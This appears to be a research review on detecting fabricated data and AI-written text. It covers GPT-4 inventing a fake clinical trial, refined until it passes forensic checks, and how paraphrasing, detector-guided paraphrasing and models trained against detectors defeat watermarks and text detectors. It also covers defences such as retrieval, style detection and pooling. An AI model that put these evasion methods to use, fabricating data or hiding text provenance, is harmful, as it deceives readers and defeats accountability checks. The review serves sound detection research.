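### Checks on retracted papers

Paid volunteers may not invent data the same way as researchers whose careers depend on the result. Crone (2025), in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, compared 70 psychology papers retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 similar papers from the same journals and years.

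Effect size was again the most effective check. The median difference between groups was 0.95 standard deviations in the retracted papers and 0.57 in the others. When Crone compared individual retracted papers with their own controls, 19 of 36 had significantly larger effects. Some of these papers may have drawn attention because their effects were implausibly large, in which case the sample overstates how well this check works.

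GRIM barely distinguished the two groups. In the retracted papers, 98.0% of testable means were possible, compared with 98.5% in the controls. Crone had to estimate many group sizes from the total number of participants, so these figures are rough. But a result this close suggests that few fabricators made up their means directly.

The retracted papers also had fewer mismatches between test statistics and p-values, with minor errors in 5.9% of tests compared with 9.3% in the controls. Crone suggests that fabricators may take extra care over their reporting to avoid suspicion. If so, investigators who look for sloppy reporting would suspect the wrong papers.

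### Datasets made by a language model

In 2023 Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare had the language model GPT-4 invent a clinical trial comparing two kinds of cornea transplant for keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea. According to Medical Device Network, they chose the conclusion that one operation had worse outcomes than the other, which the evidence did not support, and GPT-4 produced data to match.

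In *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, Matthias Wjst, a medical researcher outside the group that gave him the dataset, lists seven flaws in the data. No values were missing, which he considers impossible in a real trial. Some patients' names did not match their sex. Too many patients were 17, and some had surgery planned for weekends. Visual acuity took only five different values, and the second and third digits of two measurements were unevenly distributed.

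The psychologists knew how their experiments worked but exaggerated the effects, while GPT-4 got simple facts about hospitals wrong. The digit check, which failed on data invented by people, found something in GPT-4's data. The relations between variables looked mostly acceptable to Wjst, though he had no genuine dataset for comparison.

Another dataset shows how a language model can lose such relations. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, Barr and colleagues (2025) explored legitimate uses of artificial data by having GPT-4o, a later model, generate records of 6,166 operations. Every column was complete, all the averages and ranges were plausible, and each patient's body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) matched their height and weight.

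But the extremes they report are strange. Heights ran from 150 to 199 cm, weights from 45 to 149 kg, and body mass index from 11.4 to 66.2. Within those ranges, an index of 11.4 requires a patient about 199 cm tall and 45 kg, and 66.2 requires one about 150 cm tall and 149 kg. GPT-4o had apparently generated heights and weights independently. The average height, weight, age and length of stay also lay near the middle of their ranges, as if every value were equally likely, whereas real hospital stays are mostly short, with a few very long ones. A reader who checked one column at a time could easily miss all of this.

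### Once the maker knew the checks

Taloni's group then tested what happens when whoever fabricates the data knows what the checks detect. Wjst, who had criticized the first dataset, joined them and helped write the second study, as he recounts in Science Surf's *Fighting AI with AI*.

In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for three fictional eye trials and ran 304 tests on them. Of these tests, 103 (33.9%) found signs of fabrication. The most common signs were mismatches between name and gender, first visits at weekends, and correlations below 0.1 between study variables, with 12 of each. There were also nine errors in calculating ages and seven cases of repetitive last digits.

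The researchers then used these findings to instruct a customised version of GPT-4o, which made 12 more datasets. The same analysis now found 14 signs of fabrication in 304 tests (4.6%), and four of the 12 datasets passed as authentic. The other eight still had problems, such as suspiciously shaped distributions.

In one round, the maker removed most of the signs that the investigators knew how to find. Real clinical records also contain errors and odd distributions, so how suspicious the remaining 14 signs are depends on how many a real dataset would show. The four successful datasets passed a known list of checks, but a new check might still have caught them. The study used a 2024 model, and models have improved greatly since, so a similar attempt today would probably do better.

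The psychologists in Hartgerink's studies had no such list. Hartgerink and colleagues recognised that people who invent data could use published checks to test it until none of the checks flagged it, and that publishing might start a competition. They published anyway, arguing that secrecy would mostly help people who could already evade the checks, because fewer others could then investigate suspicious data.

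Some investigators have had more success by asking for individual patient data. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) describes an audit by editors of the journal *Anaesthesia*, who examined such data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020. They judged that 44% of the trials contained false data and 26% contained fabricated data. The article also warns that invented patient records can be plausible enough to escape automatic flagging.

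Someone whose invented data pass every statistical check still has to prove that the trial took place. Wjst points out that GPT-4's invented trial would have no entry in any study registry, no written procedures and no backup copy of the data to show an investigating committee.

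## Paraphrasing watermarked AI text

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a language model's developer adds to everything the model writes, so that anyone with the key can recognise the text later. Someone who wants to hide where the text came from may paraphrase it, usually with a second language model. This weakens the watermark, but the second model can leave traces of its own.

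### How a green-list watermark works

The best-known design comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each choice, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well that token would continue the text. The watermark adds three steps between the scoring and the choice:

1. A secret function turns the previous token into a number, which sets the starting point of a random number generator.
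2. The generator splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.

The bonus usually leads the model to pick a green word when several words fit about equally well, but it rarely changes the choice when only one word fits. The watermark is therefore weak in text that leaves the model little freedom, such as a well-known quotation.

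To test a text, the key holder recreates the list for each position and counts the green tokens. This doesn't require the model itself. In a text of T tokens written without the watermark, about γT should be green by chance. The z-score measures how far the actual count G exceeds that number, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text has 200 tokens. Without a watermark, about 100 tokens would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If 130 are green, z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. A threshold of 4 would flag this text, and would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts.

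### Why long texts keep some of the signal

In this design, a token's colour depends only on the token itself and the one before it. If a paraphrase keeps two neighbouring tokens together, the second keeps its colour, but changing either token makes the colour at that position random again.

Suppose a paraphrase of the 200-token text keeps one pair in three. The kept tokens are still 65% green and the others are 50% green, so the overall share falls to 55%. The text then has 110 green tokens and a z-score of 1.4, which is too low for the detector to flag it. But a 1,600-token text with the same 55% share would have 880 green tokens, compared with the 800 expected by chance, and a z-score of 4.

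If the green share is γ(1 + ε), the test needs about T = z²(1 − γ)/(γε²) tokens to reach a score of z. Halving the surplus ε quadruples the number of tokens required.

In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2024) measured how well a watermark in text from an early Llama model could be detected after paraphrasing. The experiments date from 2023, and the models that wrote and paraphrased the text are long out of date. Before paraphrasing, the watermark's AUROC was above 0.999. After GPT-3.5 and DIPPER, a paraphrasing model built by other researchers, rewrote the text, the AUROC stayed above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts that were about 600 tokens long before paraphrasing.

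People removed more of the watermark than either program did. Kirchenbauer and colleagues paid 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked passages and offered gift certificates to those who best removed the watermark while keeping the meaning. On average, the test still detected the watermark after about 800 tokens of rewritten text, at a threshold that would wrongly flag one text in 100,000.

The appendix to *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* gives the results for each writer. The test caught two of them after only about 250 tokens, while one strong paraphraser hadn't submitted enough text for reliable detection. These token counts combine all the passages a writer reworked, so a single short essay by a careful writer would probably go undetected.

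A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 can still miss most watermarked texts at a low false-positive rate. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) had a Llama 3 model paraphrase watermarked texts of roughly 200 to 600 tokens. The green-list watermark's AUROC was still 0.84, but detection at 1% false positives fell from 100% to 29.5%. Unigram, a variant that uses the same green list throughout, still caught 60.9%. With a fixed list, changing a word's neighbours doesn't affect whether the word counts as green.

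### The paraphraser's own traces

Any part of a watermark that remains after paraphrasing is a surviving signal. Paraphrasing can also add evasion traces, because the paraphraser is usually a language model with its own stylistic patterns.

In an early example, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built a paraphrasing model called DIPPER and ran text from three language models through it at increasing strengths (*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*). For GPT-2 text, at a 1% false positive rate, the strongest setting cut watermark detection from 100% to 57.2% and detection by DetectGPT from 70.3% to 4.6%. DetectGPT is a zero-shot detector, meaning it isn't trained on labelled examples. It uses a language model to measure how predictable the text is.

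By contrast, paraphrasing raised the detection rate of RankGen, a model designed to rank possible continuations of a passage, from 13.5% to 28.5%. The rate rose with every increase in paraphrasing strength for all three models' text, but RankGen still missed more than 70% of the paraphrases.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect in two newer detectors, Fast-DetectGPT (a faster successor to DetectGPT) and RADAR (which its developers trained against a paraphraser). They reported that plain paraphrasing raised detection at a 1% false positive rate by 8.57% on RADAR and 15.03% on Fast-DetectGPT.

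These are relative changes, not percentage points, and they don't match the paper's table. In the table, RADAR's detection rate rises from 12.4% to 14.0%, a relative gain of 13%, and Fast-DetectGPT's rises from 32.3% to 32.6%, a relative gain of 1%. On either set of figures, paraphrasing exposed few additional texts at this threshold.

The AUROC changed much more, from 0.77 to 0.88 for RADAR and from 0.67 to 0.87 for Fast-DetectGPT, probably because paraphrasing made the AI texts unusually predictable. Cheng and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict a text easily. It averaged 15.0 for human texts and 14.9 for the original AI texts, many of which came from older models, but only 9.3 for the paraphrases.

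*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) shows why the AUROC alone is misleading here. The study tested nine detectors on text from 11 language models before and after one pass through DIPPER. The AUROC rose for five detectors, but all nine caught fewer AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. For the zero-shot detector Binoculars, the AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94 while the share of AI texts it caught fell from 74% to 68%.

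Paraphrasing made the AI texts' scores more alike. It probably raised the scores of texts that Binoculars had misclassified as human, including some from older models, and lowered those of the most obvious machine texts.

Shill and Nandi also paraphrased the human texts. At the threshold that flagged 1% of untouched human texts, Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased ones, and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. Binoculars distinguished paraphrased AI texts from paraphrased human texts with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.85 for untouched texts.

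So a detector run on paraphrased text is partly detecting that a machine reworded it, regardless of who wrote the original. It could also flag an essay that a person wrote and then asked a chatbot to polish.

Replacing words with synonyms hid AI text from Binoculars much better than paraphrasing with DIPPER did. With about a fifth of the words replaced, detection fell from 74% to 30%. A synonym is often less predictable than the original word, so it removes the regularity that zero-shot detectors rely on, whereas paraphrasing with a language model tends to restore it. Detection by RADAR, a trained classifier, fell less, from an already low 24% to 16%.

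### Paraphrasing guided by a detector

Cheng and colleagues also tested a paraphraser guided by a detector's scores, which the paraphrasers described so far did not have. With RoBERTa-Large as the guiding detector, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by an average of 87.88% across eight detectors. This is again a relative change, and here it matches the table. Excluding RoBERTa-Large, the average fall is still about 86%.

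The table gives detection at 1% false positives, followed by the AUROC.

| Detector | Original AI text | Plain paraphrase | Paraphrase guided by RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large (trained, the guide) | 16.3%, 0.79 | 9.6%, 0.79 | 0.0%, 0.15 |
| RoBERTa-Base (trained) | 18.2%, 0.75 | 11.9%, 0.76 | 0.0%, 0.32 |
| MAGE (trained) | 76.8%, 0.98 | 61.6%, 0.97 | 14.2%, 0.77 |
| RADAR (trained) | 12.4%, 0.77 | 14.0%, 0.88 | 4.4%, 0.77 |
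| Fast-DetectGPT (zero-shot) | 32.3%, 0.67 | 32.6%, 0.87 | 0.3%, 0.34 |
| GLTR (zero-shot) | 17.4%, 0.73 | 4.9%, 0.78 | 0.1%, 0.40 |
| Green-list watermark | 100.0%, 1.00 | 29.5%, 0.84 | 13.1%, 0.77 |
| Unigram watermark | 99.9%, 1.00 | 60.9%, 0.93 | 29.4%, 0.83 |

This is large-scale transfer, since the evasion used only one of the eight detectors. The text also stayed readable. Across four different guides, the language model GPT-4o rated the quality of 87% of the guided paraphrases as 4 or 5 out of 5.

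Cheng and colleagues argue that the transfer happens because every good detector has to avoid flagging human writing, so good detectors converge on roughly the same criteria for human text. A text that comes closer to meeting one detector's criteria then comes closer to meeting the others' as well.

The table supports this only in part. If the guided text had reached a shared human region, every detector would have an AUROC near 0.5, which is no better than guessing. RoBERTa-Base, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR fell well below that, so they usually ranked the guided text as more human than text written by people. MAGE and RADAR stayed at 0.77, so they still usually ranked it as more machine-like.

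When MAGE guided the paraphrasing, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.67 on the original AI text to 0.30. An operator who knew that the ranking had flipped could reverse the scores and get 0.70, slightly better than on the original text.

The explanation also suggests that a better detector should be a better guide. MAGE caught far more of the original texts than the other three guides, but using it as the guide lowered detection by 84.94% on average. RoBERTa-Large caught only 16.3% of the original texts, yet using it lowered detection slightly more, by 87.88%. This is weak evidence against it, because the average reductions for all four guides were similar, between about 81% and 88%.

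The watermark results need a different explanation, because a watermark test only counts green tokens and doesn't compare the text with human writing. Plain paraphrasing had already caused most of the drop in detection, and guidance further reduced detection of the green-list watermark from 29.5% to 13.1%. Perhaps the guided paraphraser kept fewer of the original word pairs, but the paper doesn't test this.

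All eight detectors were fixed. Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers could train more robust detectors on guided paraphrases, which would show whether the paraphrases share a trace that these eight missed.

### Matching text against past outputs

A provider can also detect paraphrased text by its meaning, which a paraphrase is supposed to preserve. In Krishna and colleagues' retrieval method, the provider stores everything its model writes. To check a text, it searches the store for a passage with similar content and flags the text if the match is close enough.

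A 2023 test of the method used a store of 15 million outputs from one model. At a 1% false positive rate, the method caught 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the style of old books and 80.4% of those based on Wikipedia. It may do worse on Wikipedia because many passages there cover similar subjects, so a human text can closely resemble a stored one.

Retrieval also avoids a theoretical limit on text detectors. *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2025) shows that no detector's AUROC can exceed ½ + V − V²/2, where V is the total variation distance between human and AI text. V is the largest possible difference between the probability that a human text falls in a given set of texts and the probability that an AI text does. If V is 0.1, the limit is about 0.6. As models write more like people, V shrinks and the limit falls. Krishna and colleagues reply that this limit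 doesn't apply to retrieval, because retrieval only checks whether the model has already written something similar, however human the text looks.

Repeated paraphrasing still weakens retrieval. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, reports that five rounds of paraphrasing reduced detection accuracy by 75%. The survey adds that nobody knows whether the text kept its meaning, so the evader may have lost the original content while avoiding detection.

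Retrieval also has trouble when AI text is mixed into a longer human document. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that when only a tenth of a document came from the model, retrieval got worse as the document grew, because the whole document resembled the stored passage less. A watermark test that searches for the most suspicious stretch of text kept improving with length.

Retrieval also has practical limits. It requires the provider to keep its users' outputs, which raises privacy concerns, and it can't recognise text from another company's model or from a model run on someone's own computer. Cheng and colleagues did not include retrieval among their eight detectors, so their results don't show whether guided paraphrasing would defeat it.

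### Reconstructing the original text

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, try to undo the paraphrase before running a detector. They trained a language model on pairs of original and paraphrased texts to turn a paraphrase back into something like the original. A separate classifier first checks whether a text is a paraphrase. If it is, the system generates 100 reconstructions, picks the one whose style differs most from the paraphrase, and runs an ordinary detector on it.

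The tests included paraphrased human texts, which the detector was supposed to recognise as human even though paraphrasing makes some detectors flag human writing. On Reddit comments, reconstruction raised the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.77 to 0.89 and that of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.66 to 0.84. Across seven detectors and three kinds of text, only one of the 21 results got worse.

The paper's headline gain of 22% is an average of relative changes, and the average absolute rise in AUROC was about 0.12. Rivera Soto and colleagues don't report detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, so the gain at the thresholds a university would need is unknown.

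The method depends on patterns that paraphrasers share. A system trained on film reviews raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on scientific abstracts from 0.83 to 0.90. It could also partly reconstruct text paraphrased by GPT-4, although it had never trained on GPT-4's paraphrases. But those paraphrases already kept more of the original wording. This test also measured only how closely the reconstruction matched the original, not whether a detector then flagged it.

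Shill and Nandi paraphrased texts five more times and scored the new versions, hoping that an evader couldn't control what came out. They report that this had the opposite of the effect they wanted. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on unaltered AI text, and from 0.96 to 0.77 on text that had already been paraphrased.

The two results are compatible because Shill and Nandi did not train a model to reverse the paraphrase. Each new paraphrase replaced more of the original signal with the paraphraser's own patterns, in both human and AI texts. Reconstruction is meant to remove those patterns.

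### Combining detectors

If paraphrasing defeats some detectors more than others, a combination might hold up better than any one of them. In *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, Shportko and Verbitsky (2025) used a random forest to combine Binoculars, a trained RoBERTa classifier, and a third component based on five simple features of the text, such as how much sentence length varies and how often punctuation appears. To test the combination, they had a commercial rewriting service paraphrase 201 AI texts.

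The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 1.

| Detector or combination | Before paraphrasing | After paraphrasing | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.750 | 0.553 | 0.196 |
| RoBERTa + Binoculars | 0.764 | 0.577 | 0.188 |
| Text features + Binoculars | 0.804 | 0.634 | 0.170 |
| All three | 0.806 | 0.672 | 0.135 |
| Text features + RoBERTa | 0.764 | 0.651 | 0.113 |
| RoBERTa | 0.759 | 0.659 | 0.099 |
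| Text features | 0.721 | 0.668 | 0.053 |

The two best combinations before paraphrasing both included Binoculars, and paraphrasing hurt every combination with Binoculars more than any without it. Adding detectors to Binoculars reduced the loss because the other two were less sensitive to rewording. The full combination still ranked first after paraphrasing, but its lead over the five text features alone was only 0.004, far too small to be meaningful with so few texts.

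The scores after paraphrasing are also less impressive than they look. Shportko and Verbitsky mixed the 201 paraphrases with 201 human texts, and the full combination had an F1 score of 0.672. If F1 here measures how well a detector finds AI text, as it usually does, a program that flagged all 402 texts would score 0.667.

The drop is less certain, because the earlier scores come from a much larger test set that may have had a different mix of human and AI texts. The components had also never trained on the rewriting service's output. A combination retrained on such paraphrases might rely less on Binoculars and more on the features that rewording leaves intact.

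## Language models trained to fool text detectors

A paraphraser changes a text after a model has written it, but researchers can also train the model itself until a chosen detector tends to score its writing as human. They can run other detectors on the trained model's writing to measure how much easier or harder it has become for them to catch.

Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, trained six versions of Llama-2, an open language model from 2023, each to fool a different detector. They then ran all six detectors on passages of about 120 tokens from every version. The models and most of the detectors are now out of date, but the experiment includes tests of each detector on versions trained to fool the others.

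### Six detectors and six trained models

RoBERTa-large and RoBERTa-base are classifiers that OpenAI trained on examples of human and GPT-2 text. The other four detectors are zero-shot, meaning they aren't trained on such examples. Log probability measures how likely each word is according to a language model, and log rank measures how high the word ranks among the model's predictions. DetectGPT rewords a passage slightly and measures the change in log probability, and DetectLLM does the same with log rank. Such rewording usually makes machine text clearly less probable but has little effect on human text. All four detectors used the original Llama-2 to compute these scores, an advantage that a real investigator may not have.

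The table gives each detector's AUROC on the original model and on the six trained versions.

| Version of the model | RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-base | Log probability | Log rank | DetectGPT | DetectLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Trained against RoBERTa-large | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Trained against RoBERTa-base | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
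| Trained against log probability | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Trained against log rank | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Trained against DetectGPT | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Trained against DetectLLM | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The table has 30 results in which a version of the language model was tested on a detector it had not trained against. In 18 of them, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05, which counts as transfer. Training against RoBERTa-large lowered its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.63 and that of the smaller RoBERTa-base from 0.78 to 0.55. The AUROCs of DetectGPT and DetectLLM, another pair that works alike, also fell together.

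Another nine AUROCs stayed within 0.02 of their original values. DetectGPT's, for example, was 0.81 both before and after training against RoBERTa-large. This suggests that whatever these detectors pick up was still in the text, but the training could also have removed one sign of machine writing and added another of equal strength. The AUROC would be the same in either case.

The remaining three scores rose by 0.03 to 0.05. Training against DetectLLM raised RoBERTa-large's score from 0.84 to 0.89 and RoBERTa-base's from 0.78 to 0.82, and training against DetectGPT raised RoBERTa-large's from 0.84 to 0.87. These rises are the only possible evidence of an evasion trace, and they are weak evidence because they are small, the table has no margins of error, and the training may only have strengthened a sign that was already there.

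Similar design doesn't explain all of the transfer. Log probability and log rank use nearly the same information, but training against log rank cut RoBERTa-large to 0.58, further than training against RoBERTa-large itself did, while training against log probability left it at 0.86. This is possibly because the log-rank version drifted further from the original model. Its perplexity on human web text rose from 8.7 to 9.7, the most that Nicks and colleagues allowed, compared with 9.0 for the log-probability version.

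### Whether stronger detectors make better targets

Nicks and colleagues found that evasion transferred better to other detectors when the detector used in training was harder to beat. Training against log probability lowered that detector's AUROC to 0.32, but lowered the median across all six detectors only from 0.80 to 0.74. Training against RoBERTa-large and log rank lowered their own AUROCs only to 0.63 and 0.61, but lowered the median to 0.65 and 0.60, respectively. Their explanation is that a strong detector relies on features that any accurate detector would use, so a model has to change those features to evade it.

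The evidence for this is thin. It rests on five of the six detectors, because Nicks and colleagues excluded DetectGPT as an outlier. DetectGPT was fairly easy to beat, at 0.47, yet training against it produced the lowest median, 0.53.

They also trained versions against four commercial detectors. Originality's score fell from 0.99 to 0.62 and Winston's from 0.53 to 0.20, but only the version trained against Originality did well against the other detectors, which fits the explanation. But Sapling's score hardly changed, from 0.75 to 0.74, and training against it hardly affected the overall median either, so a detector that resists training isn't necessarily a useful target. In Cheng and colleagues' paraphrasing experiments, the most accurate detector was no better as a guide than the others.

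An evader may not need access to the detector it wants to fool. Training against the free RoBERTa-large detector lowered the score of Originality, a commercial detector, from 0.99 to 0.69, probably because Originality uses a similar model to RoBERTa-large. The paper reports an average fall of 0.15 across commercial detectors, but the figures in its table average about 0.08, with the small changes in the other three detectors cancelling out.

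Training a model to evade a detector hurts detection more at a strict threshold. In a test on creative writing, a different model trained against Originality lowered the detector's AUROC only from 0.94 to 0.85, but its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 89% to 32%. A second round of training cut that rate to 23%.

### Training too hard

Nicks and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-2 against the commercial detector GPTZero, each with a looser limit than the last on how far its writing could drift. GPTZero's AUROC fell to 0.16, 0.14 and 0.06. The first two versions wrote plausible text. The third had a perplexity of 29.8 on human text, and it continued an abstract about brain imaging with text about two "lost" British Army battalions at Singapore that "fell foul of Zener Cards", which are cards used to test for telepathy.

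Any reader would notice that something was wrong. GPTZero's scores also separated this nonsense from human writing almost perfectly, but they rated the nonsense as more likely to be human. The exact figures are doubtful because the AUROC listed here for one version is 0.16, while another table in the paper lists 0.57 for a version with the same perplexity.

Moderate training did much less harm. One version cut RoBERTa-large's AUROC to 0.62, and GPT-4 preferred the original model's text to that version's about half the time. A version trained with a looser limit cut the AUROC to 0.28, and GPT-4 preferred the original's text 59% of the time. People were somewhat harsher, favouring the original model over the version trained against Originality in 61% of their judgements. Developers see a similar decline in quality when they train a model too hard against a reward model, a program that scores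 the model's answers.

Training a model to evade a detector can also make its text less varied without turning it into nonsense. Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, trained a small Llama model to evade their own copy of a leading detector. The share of its texts that passed rose from 1.5% to 98.5%, but the texts became shorter, simpler and less varied. A second detector might be able to use these changes as a sign of evasion. The researchers entered two versions in a competition whose detectors they had never seen, and came sixth and seventh. They conclude that the evasion only partly transferred to those detectors.

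### Newer detectors and retrained ones

In *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a paraphrasing model to evade MAGE, a classifier far stronger than the two RoBERTa detectors, while requiring the model to preserve the text's meaning. They compared their model with StealthRL, an evasion system from other researchers. The table shows the share of AI texts that each detector missed at a fixed threshold.

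| Detector | Original AI text | Paraphraser trained against MAGE | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 1% | 73% | 2% |
| RoBERTa | 32% | 58% | 54% |
| RADAR | 28% | 36% | 1% |
| Binoculars | 47% | 92% | 99% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 53% | 91% | 100% |

Training a paraphraser to evade MAGE also made it much better at evading Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, but only slightly better at evading RADAR. On another collection of texts, MAGE missed 86% of the output from the paraphraser trained against it, but only 19% from one trained against RADAR. MAGE therefore still caught most of the output from a capable evader trained against a different detector.

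StealthRL's rewriting seems to have left a trace that RADAR could detect. It hid nearly all AI-generated text from Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, but the share that RADAR missed fell from 28% to 1%. StealthRL also preserved the original meaning much less well than the other paraphraser, so RADAR may have detected the heavy rewriting itself.

*Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026), in contrast, describes a rewriting system trained with feedback from one detector, whose texts passed three detectors it had not been trained against at least 99% of the time. The paper suggests that the system had learned to write more like people rather than to exploit one detector's weaknesses. But at least two of the three were easy to fool. Translating texts into another language and back got 99.8% past one and 74.4% past another. None of the three appears to measure an author's style.

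Retraining helps detectors, within limits. Galat and Rizoiu (2026) took the top five places in the same competition that Tommasel and Rodriguez entered. Their paper, *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, reports that detectors retrained on the previous year's winning evasions easily caught them. Attempts to imitate the human texts in the detectors' training data failed completely. Text in literary styles far outside that data still evaded detection, up to about 50 times as often as text from earlier methods. Adding old-fashioned prose to the training data did not fix this. A person would notice these styles in many settings, such as a page of product reviews.

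### A detector that measures writing style

Most of the detectors so far either measure how predictable the words are or learn general differences between human and machine text. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026) tests StyleDetect, which looks for an author's style instead. It uses a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts by the same author, whatever their subject. The network learned to do this from the writing of human authors, but it also separates language models from people. StyleDetect compares a new text with 100 samples of a language model's writing.

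The next table gives AUROCs on Reddit comments. The first three rows are averages over three language models that the researchers trained directly. The other rows cover rewritten text from a different set of models, so they have a separate baseline.

| Text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | SemDetect | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Trained against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
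| Trained against StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Before rewriting | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Rewritten by DIPPER | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Rewritten by TinyStyler | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Training a language model to evade Fast-DetectGPT cut the detector's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35. The evasion transferred fully to Binoculars, which also relies on word probabilities and fell from 0.66 to 0.34. StyleDetect barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.96, so the style signal had survived. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars would also separate human from machine text as well as before the training if their scores were reversed.

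TinyStyler, a tool that rewrites text in another person's style, had the opposite effect. It lowered StyleDetect's score from 0.98 to 0.87 but raised Binoculars' score from 0.79 to 0.92 and Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.71 to 0.89. Hiding one author's style left a trace in the word probabilities. DIPPER's paraphrases show the same trade-off, but milder.

StyleDetect had an unfair advantage in this comparison, because it used 100 samples from the original versions of the models under test, while Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars had none. Rivera Soto and colleagues therefore built SemDetect, which uses the same 100 samples but compares the texts' meaning rather than their style. It scored only 0.67 on the original models, so the samples alone don't account for StyleDetect's success.

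The paper also tested whether StyleDetect needs samples from the same model that wrote the text. On a stricter measure, AUROC restricted to false-positive rates of at most 1%, it scored between 0.81 and 0.92 with samples from the same model and between 0.75 and 0.91 with samples from a different one. Modern language models apparently share much of their style. However, this test seems to have used ordinary output, so it doesn't show how well samples from another model would work for detecting text from a model trained to evade detection.

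Training directly against StyleDetect also failed, leaving its score at 0.96. Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that each person writes differently, so training a model merely to sound less like a machine doesn't lead it to any real person's style. The result may also reflect the training method, and stronger training might have lowered StyleDetect's score further.

### Imitating a particular person

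If that argument is right, an evader needs a specific person to imitate. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested this by building a paraphraser designed to match a named author's style and get a low detection score. On single documents, it beat all nine of their detectors, including StyleDetect, although it had not been trained against any of them. Its rewrites stayed fairly close to the originals in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.86 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for TinyStyler.

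Some of the rewritten texts stand out in other ways. One product review praising a blender misspells "consistency" as "consistancy", and one blog post is entirely in capitals. Misspellings and capitals are fairly common online, but they would look odd in a student essay or a scientific paper.

Language models can now imitate individual writers to some extent without special training. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models wrote from a short, ordinary request, the detectors missed at most 1% of the passages. When the models imitated a particular author, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality 18%.

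All three detectors did worst on scientific writing, where they missed between 24% and 29% of the imitations. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages as AI-written, and Originality flagged 19. These detectors are much better than the ones in the 2024 experiment, in which GPTZero's AUROC on ordinary Llama-2 text was 0.57. Epoch AI did not test the detectors against models trained to evade them.

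A general-purpose language model may not be a useful second detector either. When Rivera Soto and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to tell human comments from machine-written ones, it did no better than guessing, even on unaltered text.

### Pooling documents from one source

A sign too faint to identify one document can become clear across many. Suppose machine texts score d standard deviations higher than human texts on average, and an investigator averages the scores of N documents from one source. The difference between the averages stays the same, but the random variation shrinks by a factor of √N. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the documents are independent, then

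AUROC = Φ(d√N / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

Nicks and colleagues found that doubling the length of each passage raised RoBERTa-large's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92 on the original model, but only from 0.63 to 0.67 on the version trained to evade it. If doubling the length is like pooling two passages, the formula predicts almost exactly these results (0.92 and 0.68), so the extra text helped as much as expected given how little signal remained. They concluded that longer texts give little protection against such training, but at this rate, pooling about 25 passages would raise the AUROC on the evasive model to 0.95.

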